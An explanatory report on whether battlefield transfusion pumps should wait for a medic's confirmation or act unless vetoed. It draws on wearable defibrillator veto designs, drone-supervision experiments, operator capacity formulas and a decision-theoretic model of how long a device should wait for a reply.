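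Both vest makers forbid anyone except the patient to press the buttons. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management*, a guide for first responders, calls the warning a consciousness test, and Kestra tells families that pressing the button for the patient may interfere with lifesaving treatment. A helper's press falsely signals that the patient is awake. Responders who want to use their own defibrillator should first disconnect the monitor from the vest's electrode belt. A pump that accepts a medic's veto lets someone other than the patient stop treatment, which these manufacturers forbid, so the vests' results are not evidence for that design.

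### Asking the casualty instead

Having the pump prompt the casualty to press a button is a poor way to recover the vest's advantage when treating bleeding, whether or not the casualty presses it.

Fibrillation makes a casualty unconscious within seconds, but blood loss does so gradually, and a casualty can be awake and talking when a transfusion is overdue. An answer from the casualty therefore can't serve as a veto on transfusion, although it makes the most extreme stage of shock less likely.

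A casualty who doesn't answer may not need blood. A medic may have given a sedative or a strong painkiller, a head injury can leave someone unresponsive with normal blood pressure, and a blast may have damaged the casualty's hearing or hands. If a fifth of the casualties who don't need blood are unresponsive for reasons like these, silence can multiply the odds of needing it by at most five, compared with a thousand in the vest example. The vest's users are also a selected group. Their training may last an hour or more, and Reek and colleagues report that about 5% of those prescribed a vest can't handle it safely.

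A change in responsiveness is more useful than a single answer. If a casualty has pressed a button every few minutes and then stops, and nobody has given a sedative, their condition has probably got worse. *Wearable cardioverter defibrillator having adjustable alarm time*, a patent by Breske, Finch and colleagues (2021), describes a vest that would set its confirmation or response time from the wearer's position or movement, which can be measured without a button. On a stretcher, the software would have to separate the casualty's movements from those of the people carrying it. Even if it could, responsiveness is better used as one more measurement for the algorithm than as permission to treat.

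### What a working veto needs

If a casualty cannot exercise the veto, the medic has to. The medic's silence may mean only that the warning went unnoticed, so the design must ensure that the warning reaches the medic. Vibration works for the vest because the patient is wearing it, but a pump vibrating on one casualty will not alert a medic kneeling beside another, so the medic needs to wear or carry the alarm.

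The alarm also has to stay believable. Forty-nine of the Swiss patients averaged at least one alarm a day. Kovacs and colleagues found that frequent alarms did not reduce the hours people wore the vest, but one patient in the Berlin study stopped wearing it because of frequent artefacts and then had a sudden cardiac death. A medic can likewise switch off a pump that keeps raising false alarms, and then neither default helps the casualty.

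Twenty-five seconds can be enough for a vest patient because the decision requires no examination, and a patient who can press the buttons probably doesn't need the shock. A medic has to judge whether the infusion is right, which may mean finishing a task, walking over and looking at the wound. A medic's window should therefore be at least as long as the vest's, and probably longer, but the harm from waiting limits how far a designer can extend it.

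The medic also has to be able to reach the veto control. ZOLL's *LifeVest System WCD 3100 Training Manual*, for an older model, explains that the buttons light up red so that patients can find them in the dark. Requiring two buttons at once presumably prevents accidental vetoes, but a medic with one hand on a wound would struggle to press both. A single button on the wrist would be easier to reach, though a medic who pressed it from a distance would be vetoing a treatment without seeing the casualty.

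Finally, the stop has to stay in force. The vest's stop lapses when the patient lets go, which is sensible when letting go may mean that the patient has fainted. The Berlin patients pressed the button 1.9 times on average for each false alarm they stopped. In Ringquist and colleagues' data, the median tachycardia lasted about 50 seconds longer before the shock when patients had used the buttons. A medic, however, lets go to use the hand for something else, so a pump that resumed its countdown on release would override a decision the medic had not changed.

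A permanent stop has the opposite fault. A medic might veto an infusion because the line has come out, fix the line, and forget to restart the pump. One compromise is to keep the stop in force until the medic lifts it or the casualty's measurements get clearly worse. If the measurements get worse, the device makes a new announcement with a full veto window.

A medic can still usefully veto an infusion after the pump starts, because it takes minutes, whereas the vest's shock is over in an instant. If the pump runs at 100 millilitres a minute and the medic stops it after one minute, the patient receives only 100 millilitres. The stop button should therefore work throughout the infusion as well as during the countdown. A rapid injection of a sedative is more like the shock, because nobody can remove the drug once it is in the vein.

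## One medic supervising several casualties

A medic with four casualties may have to answer alerts from four pumps, sometimes two at once, while kneeling beside only one casualty. No study published since 2024 appears to have tested medics or nurses in this position, though it is realistic. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* lists military transport, and transport with few or less-trained staff, among the settings where blood pressure controllers could eventually be useful. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients*, a systematic review of 21 studies, includes staff workload among its outcomes, but compares automatic with manual oxygen adjustment and does not examine how many patients on automatic control one nurse can watch.

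In the most similar experiments, people supervise several simulated drones. Like a medic with several casualties, a drone operator divides attention among processes that run by themselves for a while but get worse if neglected. The operator's job is easier because every drone is on the same display and there are no wounds to treat by hand, so a medic can probably supervise fewer casualties than an operator can drones.

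### Consent and exception with several drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulation with up to four aircraft. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that performance was clearly better with consent than with either alternative. Accounts differ on what Ruff's group found in a second study in 2004. Cummings and Mitchell write that it showed no difference, while Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, cite both studies as evidence for consent. "No difference" is probably more accurate, because Cummings and Mitchell describe the two studies separately and the 2007 paper groups them together.

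Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment seems to point the other way. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four drones that had to destroy a list of targets on schedule. After about two hours of training, each person did a quiet half-hour session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13, some of which came within a minute of each other. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) give the fullest account in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Three people used each of four kinds of decision support:

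| Decision support | What the software did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | Listed the schedule | The person |
| Timeline | Showed the schedule as coloured bars | The person |
| Recommending aid | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on moving targets to other times | The person |
| Veto | Added a box that gave the person up to 30 seconds to stop each action | The software, unless the person stopped it |

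In the quiet session, the four groups did about equally well. In the busy session, the group with the recommending aid did worst, scoring significantly lower than the veto group (p = 0.032). The veto group did about as well as the groups with the text table and the plain timeline.

The recommending aid failed because its recommendations led users to keep asking for permission to postpone targets while they neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Its warnings about the next five minutes were highly likely to come true, and those about 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less likely to, but busy operators treated them all alike. Similarly, a medic using a screen that forecasts which casualties will deteriorate might spend several minutes rearranging the evacuation order instead of treating the bleeding casualty at the top of it.

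The experiment is a poor test of the two defaults because the groups differed in which task the software helped with, as well as in whether it acted when the operator didn't respond. The recommending aid advised on the schedule, while the veto software took over arming and firing. A fair comparison would have needed a fifth group, with software that proposed each shot and waited for a click. The groups were also so small that one unusually good or bad operator could account for much of the difference, and the overall effect of decision support on the scores was not significant (p = 0.076). The result does support the idea that a busy person benefits more from having routine steps taken away than from getting extra advice to think about.

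### Wrong actions that nobody stopped

During each session, messages with an audio alert removed a few targets from the list, and the operator had to make sure that no drone attacked them. The operators destroyed seven of these targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session. Each operator had about three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly one in five and one in 24. Only the veto group's errors were missed vetoes, but the rates give some idea of how quickly checking deteriorates as load increases. A medic who missed three vetoes in ten would be doing only somewhat worse than these operators did in the busy session, and they had no casualties to treat.

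The veto and text-table groups made more of these errors than the other two, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.878). Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group had become complacent and let the software fire without checking the updated list. This group understood the current situation better than the others, so a general lack of awareness does not explain its errors. But the text-table group made similar errors without automatic firing, so overload alone may explain both groups' errors.

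Having a veto was also surprisingly tiring. The veto group had the fewest actions to carry out, yet it took about as long to answer messages as the text-table group, and both were slower than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues think that people who no longer carry out the actions have to work harder to keep track of them. If so, a medic with a veto over four pumps still has to work to keep track of all four.

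*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes several years of US Air Force simulations with fallible automation. In one experiment, operators took longer to plan routes when automation was high, because they spent time checking its work. In another, operators with high automation missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. A medic who checks every announcement may not finish before the veto window closes, and one who has stopped checking won't use the veto at all. The second problem is likely to get worse as pumps become more reliable, because medics will see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them.

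Missed vetoes have led to deaths outside the laboratory. In the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery set to fire unless vetoed gave its crew about 15 seconds to intervene. Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training. A longer window might not have saved the aircraft, since the crew would still have been looking at the same wrong information.

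### What overloaded operators did

In the busy session, some operators could no longer keep up with four drones. They coped in two ways, and Cummings and Mitchell describe one operator as an example of each.

One operator concentrated on two drones at a time and ignored the others. He or she missed three targets, and one drone strayed slightly into a dangerous area. Another operator tried to watch all four and took nearly five minutes to notice that one had stopped following its plan and was circling over a target. That operator missed six targets and sent a drone through a threat area, then gave up and ordered two drones home when the mission was already badly compromised. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that concentrating on fewer drones for short periods works better than dividing attention among all of them.

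Medics already drop some casualties from their attention when they triage, and the drone result suggests that they are right to. But a dropped casualty can die, whereas dropping a drone usually means only a missed target. Recommend-and-wait pumps give dropped casualties no new treatment, and act-unless-vetoed pumps give them treatment that the medic hasn't checked.

Neither kind of pump can detect whether the medic has stopped attending to a casualty on purpose or has forgotten them. A designer could let the medic state this explicitly, for instance with a button that lets the pump treat a casualty without further approval for the next ten minutes. Permission given in advance is much better evidence of what the medic wants than silence during a countdown.

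### How many casualties one medic can supervise

Researchers working on ground robots devised a simple formula for how many machines one person can control, based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the person needs to restore its performance.

capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

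If each robot can run for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one operator can manage four, attending to the other three while each one runs.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) object that this assumes a person notices every problem immediately and is always free to deal with it. They used the data from their drone experiment to measure three kinds of waiting, averaging the times over all sessions.

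| Kind of waiting | What it would be for a casualty | Average in the drone experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The medic is there, but is still working out what to do | 82 seconds |
| Queueing | The medic is busy with another casualty | 35 seconds |
| Lost awareness | The medic has not realised that the casualty needs help | 264 seconds |

The interaction time already includes the first kind, so Cummings and Mitchell added only the other two:

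capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing + lost awareness) + 1

With this change, the predicted capacity in the busy session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The veto group had the smallest drop. Automatic firing removed much of the work, but operators still lost time because they had not noticed that a drone needed attention.

Lost awareness made up 63% of waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one. It was closely linked to poor scores (a correlation of −0.89), while interaction waiting was not significantly linked to them. Part of this link comes from the task itself, since a drone that circles unnoticed is likely to miss its target. Still, it suggests that designers of casualty care devices would gain more from making sure the medic knows who needs help than from making confirmation quicker.

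Suppose each casualty's pump can run for 12 minutes before the casualty needs the medic, and each visit takes 4 minutes, including the walk. The original formula gives 12 ÷ 4 + 1, or four casualties. Now suppose a casualty who needs help waits an average of 1 minute for the medic to finish with someone else and 3 minutes because the medic has not noticed. The capacity falls to 12 ÷ (4 + 1 + 3) + 1, or 2.5, so the medic can supervise two casualties properly, but a third would sometimes go without help for too long.

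Changing the default mainly affects the neglect time. If act-unless-vetoed pumps could run for 20 minutes before a casualty needed the medic, the capacity would rise to 20 ÷ 8 + 1, or 3.5. The medic could then supervise one more casualty, provided that the pumps are usually right. Neglect time ends when the casualty's condition becomes unacceptable, and a wrong infusion could cause that sooner than no infusion would.

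These numbers are invented, and the formula is rough. The queueing term is debatable, because the medic spends that time working on another casualty and the formula already counts that work. Removing the term from the first example raises the capacity only from 2.5 to 2.7, so it matters much less than lost awareness.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the machines are similar and do not affect one another. Casualties from the same explosion may deteriorate at the same time and need the same bag of blood, and a casualty with a torn artery may have almost no neglect time. The formula also assumes the medic has no other work. A medic who spends half the time on tourniquets and dressings can supervise only about half as many pumps. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, and they cite studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than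 70% of the time.

Published figures for how many machines of other kinds one person can supervise vary widely. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite an estimate of five for combat drones and an experiment in which operators controlled up to 12 missiles that needed only high-level decisions. *GURU* mentions field studies run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, although the workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of people remotely helping automated vehicles through road works, found that they could handle several requests at once, within limits, and suggests that the real constraint is how long a vehicle can go without help.

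Porat and colleagues' work with experienced military drone operators explains some of this variation. They found that one operator could monitor the technical health of up to 15 drones but could control the mission and cameras of only three. A medic can probably also monitor many more casualties than they can make decisions about. Each request for confirmation turns a casualty who only needs watching into one who needs a decision, which is a serious drawback of recommend-and-wait when there are many casualties.

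The same research shows how much a display can help operators keep track of what they are monitoring. Five operators first monitored five drones by comparing 13 readings for each drone with a paper checklist, one drone at a time. Checking one drone took five minutes, and the operators could not imagine monitoring a sixth. Porat and colleagues then put all the drones on the screen together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. Checking a drone now took two minutes, and the operators spotted most faults within about five seconds, even with ten drones. The same five people tried each version, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. A medic's wrist display could mark each casualty's readings in the same way, which would help under either default.

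### Too early or too late

A medic who has noticed a problem still has to decide when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this decision in air traffic control, under a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. This is a looser form of management by exception than a veto window, because the controller has no countdown for deciding.

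Dekker and Woods gave four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher a scenario with two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting just after it announced a climb, so nobody knew its height or where it would go. One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately, but the others thought this would cause a scramble. Another option was to have every aircraft announce its moves in advance. A controller objected that a busy person could not use all these messages, and imagined replying, "Mind yourself, I'm taking care of an imminent situation here." Controlling only the nearest aircraft could make things worse, because nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do. The group could not agree on any intervention and more or less left the pilots to sort it out.

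Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for air traffic controllers. Controllers who intervene early have little evidence that they need to, and have to restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones are in danger, but if they wait until they know more, they have less time to act. A medic who sees one casualty's blood pressure begin to fall has the same difficulty. Going over immediately means leaving another casualty for what may be a loose sensor, but if the medic waits until the bleeding is obvious, the first casualty will have lost much more blood.

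The participants worked with still pictures of a radar screen and had no time limit, so the study shows how professionals reason about intervening but not how often they get it wrong. The difficulty does not depend on those details, however. A veto window does not remove it either, because the countdown only sets a deadline for the medic's decision, whether or not the evidence has arrived.

Dekker and Woods argue that designers typically set alarm thresholds too early or too late. They would rather have the machine show continuously how much effort it needs to keep the readings on target. This would suit a resuscitation controller well, because a pump can hold a casualty's blood pressure steady by tripling the infusion rate, and a pressure alarm would stay silent although the casualty was bleeding much faster. If the display showed the rising rate, the medic would have a reason to come over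 before the pump reached its limit or ran out of blood.

### Which default people prefer

In a survey, 206 airline pilots, most in their forties or fifties, strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and when the task was less critical. Experience may have made them cautious, as 78% said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said automation was too easy or too difficult to override, and some said both.

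The pilots leaned towards management by exception (act unless vetoed) when they had little time and a heavy workload, and towards management by consent (recommend and wait) when the task was critical. A medic with several bleeding casualties faces all three conditions, so the pilots' answers do not settle which default a medic would want. The survey also measured pilots' preferences, not their performance.

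Letting each medic choose the default would respect these preferences, but the choice might depend more on the medic's personality than on what the casualties need. In one simulation that Ruff and Calhoun describe, operators could change the automation level of an image-analysis task whenever they liked. Highly extraverted people chose the level that acted on a recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose the one that waited for their consent.

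The pilots' answers might instead suggest a device that waits for confirmation when things are quiet and acts unless vetoed when the medic is overloaded. Ruff and Calhoun report that, in a test of a related idea, operators worked faster and more accurately when software adjusted the automation of image analysis to their performance than when the level was fixed. But in a later experiment with 24 people, changes unrelated to performance worked about as well, so the benefit may have come from the change itself, perhaps by keeping people alert. Switching defaults also makes it harder for a medic to remember what a device will do.

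### Devices with different defaults

Ruff and Calhoun found that people work less well when linked tasks have different levels of automation. Operators first assigned new photography tasks to drones and then replanned the drones' routes. Each job had either low automation, which required many manual selections, or high automation, in which software did most of the steps. On average, operators finished both jobs faster when the levels matched. In a second experiment with a heavier workload, matching levels again improved performance on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun see this as evidence of mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set.

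Suppose a medic has two casualties on pumps from different manufacturers. One pump waits for confirmation and the other acts unless vetoed. Both sound an alert, and the medic, busy with a third casualty, does nothing. If the medic has mixed up the pumps, the casualty who was supposed to get blood does not, and the other gets an infusion the medic meant to prevent. By not responding, the medic has made both an error of omission and an error of commission, and may not discover either until the next visit.

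The drone experiments support this example only indirectly. Ruff and Calhoun inferred the mode errors from performance and did not record what operators believed, and their low and high levels of automation were not the same as consent and exception. The consequences could be worse for a medic, because a medic who is wrong about the automation can make a mistake by doing nothing, while a drone operator usually has to act differently to make one.

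Giving a single pump different defaults for rate changes, the first infusion and a switch of fluid also risks mode errors, because the medic has to remember three rules for one device. The medic has less to remember if every pump in the unit follows the same rules, so that the first infusion always waits for confirmation. Military buyers could require this of manufacturers, much as they require compatible connectors.

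The alert should also make clear what will happen if the medic doesn't respond. "Blood starts in 30 seconds" and "Blood will not start until you confirm" make a mode error much less likely than the same beep from both pumps, and the two alerts could have different sounds for a medic who can't look at a screen. A pump that switches defaults during treatment would need another alert for the switch. If overload triggers the switch, that alert will arrive when the medic is least able to take it in.

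## Calculating how long a device should wait

If a pump announces that it will give blood in 30 seconds, its designers need a reason for choosing that delay. A useful method for calculating it comes from office software. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the Electric Elves, a system that their research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. Friday often could not predict whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could tell it, but might not answer, and meanwhile the other attendees waited.

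A resuscitation controller presents the same problem with much more at stake, provided that the medic usually has the better judgement.

### Asking, then acting

Scerri and colleagues write a strategy as a string of letters. In H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the software agent decides. A fixed limit of five minutes led to some bad mistakes in the Electric Elves, so they wanted to calculate the limit instead. For a pump, the equivalent is to alert the medic, wait T minutes, and then start the infusion.

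Both defaults are settings of T. A pump with T = 0 acts at once. A recommend-and-wait pump has an unlimited T, and a veto window is any T in between. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) classifies software agents' delays similarly: no delay, a fixed delay, one calculated from some measure, and one that lasts until another party acknowledges the action. Unlimited waiting is still common. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports tests of five programs that let language models use tools. Four of them wait indefinitely for a person's approval, which is reasonable if the only consequence is a stalled coding job.

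The model needs three inputs to find the best T. One is the quality of each party's decision, Q_H for the medic and Q_A for the device. Another is P(t), which describes how likely a reply is at each moment. The third is the wait cost W(t), the harm that has built up by time t. If decision quality stays constant, the expected value of asking and then acting at T is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

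The integral covers the cases where the medic replies before T. The casualty then gets the benefit of the medic's decision, minus the harm from waiting for it. S(T) is the chance that the medic has not replied by T, in which case the casualty gets the benefit of the device's decision, minus the harm of waiting until T.

P(t) includes approvals as well as vetoes, so the formula applies to a veto window with a "go now" button. Without that button, a medic who approves of the pump's planned action cannot shorten the wait, which makes the window less valuable.

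### The stopping rule

Differentiating the formula shows whether a slightly longer wait would help. The result is P(T) × (Q_H − Q_A) − S(T) × W′(T), where W′ is the harm of one more minute. Dividing by S(T) gives a simple rule. The device should go on waiting while

h(T) × (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T)

Here h is the chance per minute of a reply, given that none has come so far. The left side is the expected gain from waiting another minute, which is the chance that the medic replies multiplied by how much better the medic's decision is than the device's. The right side is the harm that minute does to the casualty. Neither side includes harm already done, because nothing the device does next can change it.

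If h and W′ are both constant, neither side ever changes, so the device should either act now or wait forever. Scerri and colleagues also reach the second conclusion. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm does not accelerate, an agent that has handed a decision to its user should leave it there indefinitely, even if the total harm could become large.

A finite time-out therefore makes sense only if the harm speeds up during the wait or the chance of a reply falls. Harm from bleeding probably does speed up, since the body can compensate for a modest loss of blood but not for a large one. The chance of a reply falls as the silence continues whenever the device does not know where the medic is.

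Suppose there is an 80% chance that the medic is nearby and replies at a rate of 0.25 per minute, and a 20% chance that the medic is dead or out of contact. After seven minutes of silence, the chance that the medic is nearby has dropped to about 40%, and h has halved from 0.2 to 0.1. If the medic's decision is better than the device's by 0.02 and each minute of waiting does a steady 0.002 of harm, the device should stop waiting at about that point. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software that searches old records for a missing fact, where each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there.

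The rule can fail because it only accounts for the next minute. A medic halfway through a tourniquet has almost no chance of replying in the next minute but a good chance once the tourniquet is on. Under the rule, the pump would act at once, although waiting might be better. In a case like this, the designer has to compare the full expected values.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the medic's decision is better than the device's by 0.02, meaning two more casualties in a hundred survive when the medic decides. Suppose also that the harm per minute after t minutes of waiting is 0.002 + 0.0005t, so the first minute lowers survival by about 0.2 percentage points and each later minute lowers it by 0.05 points more than the one before.

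A medic at hand replies at a rate of 0.25 per minute, or after four minutes on average. Operators in the drone experiment took slightly longer than that on average to realise that a drone needed help. The left side of the rule is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005. The harm per minute reaches this value at six minutes, so the pump should wait six minutes and then act.

A medic treating another casualty might have a rate of 0.1. The left side then falls to 0.002, equal to the harm per minute at the start, so the best time-out is zero. The best time-out is also zero for an absent medic, because the rate is zero.

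With a larger gap between the two decisions, waiting becomes worthwhile for longer:

| Medic | Reply rate per minute | Best time-out, gap of 0.02 | Best time-out, gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At hand | 0.25 | 6 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Treating another casualty | 0.1 | 0 | 16 minutes |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 46 minutes should not be taken literally. A medic with a constant reply rate of 0.25 would almost certainly have answered long before then, and a medic who still has not answered is probably no longer at hand.

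A device that cannot tell these medics apart will often use the wrong time-out. For the gap of 0.02, the next table compares the casualty's chance of survival with what it would be if the pump acted at once.

| Medic | Time-out of 6 minutes | No time-out |
|---|---|---|
| At hand | 0.6 points better | 0.4 points better |
| Treating another casualty | 0.6 points worse | 5 points worse |
| Absent | 2.1 points worse | Worse with every minute |

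If the medic is at hand, recommend-and-wait is nearly as good as the best time-out, so a trial with attentive medics would reveal little wrong with it. It is much worse than the best time-out when the medic is busy elsewhere. This imbalance depends on the small gap, however. With a gap of 0.10 and a busy medic, acting at once loses 4 points compared with waiting up to 16 minutes, while having no time-out loses only 1.

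The example also shows the rule's weakness. Suppose the medic cannot reply for three minutes, and then replies at a rate of 0.5 per minute. With the gap of 0.02, the rule sets a wait of zero, but waiting for this medic would raise survival by about 0.3 points. If the medic cannot reply for five minutes instead, waiting lowers survival by about 0.7 points. A button that lets medics tell the pump "free in three minutes" could therefore be worth having, provided that they estimate their own delays fairly well.

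### When acting is worse than never acting

The stopping rule compares acting now only with acting later, which assumes that acting is better than doing nothing. This assumption was mostly harmless in the Electric Elves, because somebody had to decide about the meeting eventually, but it can kill a casualty if doing nothing would have been safer.

Suppose a casualty with an open abdominal wound has a 70% chance of survival without an infusion and a 65% chance with the infusion the pump has chosen, because higher blood pressure is likely to restart the bleeding. The medic is absent, so the left side of the rule is zero. If the designer has entered a harm per minute above zero, the pump starts immediately under the rule.

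A second condition prevents this. The device may act at time T only if

Q_A − W(T) > Q_N

where Q_N is the expected outcome if nobody ever gives the treatment. W can only grow, so with constant decision quality, a treatment that fails this test when the alert sounds will fail it at every later time too. No time-out, however long, turns it into a good idea.

Designers can't assume that a sensible-looking treatment will pass the test. *Prehospital plasma transfusion versus standard of care following traumatic injury*, a review, includes the British trial RePHILL, which randomised injured patients with very low blood pressure to red cells and freeze-dried plasma (209 patients) or saline (223 patients) before they reached hospital. The blood products did not reduce deaths. Because the trial compared them with saline rather than no fluid, it does not show that transfusion fails the test. However,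 the result makes it harder to justify a pump that gives a casualty the unit's last blood without human approval when saline is available.

### How much harm a minute does

Harm per minute is the most studied of the three inputs, but the results are still too uncertain to set a time-out to within a few minutes.

One approach is to ask an expert. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, measured harm in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. They described an emergency and asked what risk of immediate, painless death a person would accept for an imaginary instant cure, rather than have ordinary treatment at a given time. The accepted risk measured how bad treatment at that time was. Repeating the question for later times showed how much harm each second of delay added. In their worked example, this starts at about 33 micromorts a second.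 They also adjusted the harm for age, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and a pump could do the same. But all the emergency expertise came from one physician, Rutledge.

How harm changes with delay matters as much as its size. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) worked with trauma surgeons on software to help paramedics decide whom to transport first. They distinguish harm that grows steadily with delay from harm that stays almost negligible until a deadline and is large after it. If the deadline is known, the device should wait until just before it and then act. More often the deadline is uncertain, and the risk of having missed it grows as the device waits.

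They also point out that nobody may know when the process began. In the worked example, the clock starts at the alert. If the casualty had already been bleeding for ten minutes, the harm per minute would be 0.007 when the alert sounded, and the best time-out for a medic at hand would drop from six minutes to zero. A pump that a medic attaches late should therefore have a shorter window, and it is worth asking the medic when the injury happened.

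Studies of real casualties give some idea of how delay reduces the benefit of treatment. *Pre‐hospital transfusion of red blood cells. Part 2*, a systematic review, covers a study of US combat casualties evacuated by air. Transfusion within 15 minutes of pick-up, at a median of 36 minutes after injury, was associated with a hazard of death in the first day 0.17 times that of casualties whose treatment was delayed. For transfusion 16 to 20 minutes after pick-up, the hazard was 0.94 times as high, which is almost no benefit. *Prehospital transfusion strategies in haemorrhagic shock*, a later review, also reports that only the early transfusions helped.

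The evidence is weak for the sharp deadline these figures suggest, which a device could miss by waiting five minutes for a medic. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.04 to 0.73 and 0.41 to 2.17, overlap, and only two of the casualties who got early transfusions died. The true benefit could decline gradually or not at all over those few minutes. The casualties were also not randomly assigned to early or late transfusion.

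Without randomisation, the estimated harm of waiting can even have the wrong sign. *Predictors of mortality available at emergency department arrival* covers 124 trauma patients who needed massive transfusions. Of those who received their first red cells within 15 minutes of arrival, 54.5% died, compared with 23.7% of those who waited more than an hour. Doctors had treated the worst injured first. A designer who fitted W′ to these data would get a negative number, and the pump would wait indefinitely.

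Randomised trials avoid this bias, but they compare treatment with no treatment or another treatment, not a five-minute delay with a ten-minute one. *The Pathophysiology and Management of Hemorrhagic Shock in the Polytrauma Patient* summarises two American trials of giving plasma before patients reached hospital. In the trial that used helicopters, 23.3% of patients given plasma died within 30 days, compared with 33.0% of the others. The trial that used ambulances, with generally short journeys, found no benefit. When researchers pooled the two, plasma helped patients whose journey took more than 20 minutes. The harm from leaving a casualty untreated seems to depend on how long the casualty takes to reach hospital, so a pump might need a different time-out for the same wound when the evacuation helicopter is delayed.

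Designers can also reduce the harm per minute. Scerri and colleagues include an action that delays the harm but has a drawback of its own, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. The equivalent for a casualty might be a slow infusion of saline while the pump waits for permission to give blood. If this delayed the harm in the worked example by four minutes, the best time-out for a medic at hand would rise from six minutes to ten. In Scerri and colleagues' calculations, such delays helped most when the chance of a reply was moderate, because a user who would answer soon did not need the extra time and one who would never answer did not use it.

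### How likely a reply is

The researchers who used the Electric Elves took five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstations and an hour to answer one on a handheld computer. They took about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. With the invented harm and the gap of 0.02, the workstation's average would justify a time-out of four minutes and the handheld's would justify none. A device therefore needs more than one reply rate per person. Friday changed its strategy as its user moved around, and a pump that could locate the medic could do the same.

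Studies of hospital alarms suggest that many requests would get no useful reply. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* found that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 42% of alarms. They silenced, ignored or deactivated the rest without finding the cause, or responded late. Training raised the share of effective responses from 39% to 47%. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that a nurse was already in the room for only 35% of critical alarms, and nursing care had probably set off many of those. Both studies took place in hospitals and included many false alarms, so the figures for medics could be higher or lower.

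The inputs also affect one another. Nurses interviewed for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reported that they respond faster to alarms for severely ill patients and put emergency patients first when overworked. A casualty who is getting worse quickly may therefore suffer more from each minute without a reply but also get one sooner. If the harm and the reply rate both double, the time-out stays the same, so a designer who adjusts only for the harm will make it too short.

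The estimate is even harder when one medic has several pumps. Scerri and colleagues treat each decision in isolation, but acknowledge that a user given many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that evaluates each task separately is always optimal when several software agents share one intermittently available person. Their alternative estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it reduced the total penalty by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

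For pumps, this implies that a time-out calculated inside each device will be wrong whenever two casualties need the medic at once. The pumps would have to share information, so that a pump on a stable casualty could hold back its request while another casualty bled. Pumps may not achieve the same size of saving as Wang and colleagues' model, which penalizes delay equally in every period and assumes that agents always receive correct answers. A more practical result is that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, since the reply may come while it is still busy. A pump could request permission while it warms the blood, so that part of the wait would not delay the transfusion.

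### How much better the medic's decision is

Very little evidence exists on how a medic's decisions compare in quality with a pump's. Scerri and colleagues assumed that users' decisions about meetings were sometimes about as good as those of their software agent, Friday, and sometimes ten times better, depending on the meeting. If the range were equally wide for casualties, the calculated wait would vary from none at all to a quarter of an hour or more.

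The gap is also likely to shrink when the medic is overloaded, because a medic who answers from a distance may decide no better than the pump. Overload therefore reduces both the reply rate and the gap, which are multiplied together on the left side of the rule. If the reply rate falls from 0.25 to 0.1 and the gap from 0.02 to 0.01, the value of waiting another minute falls by four fifths.

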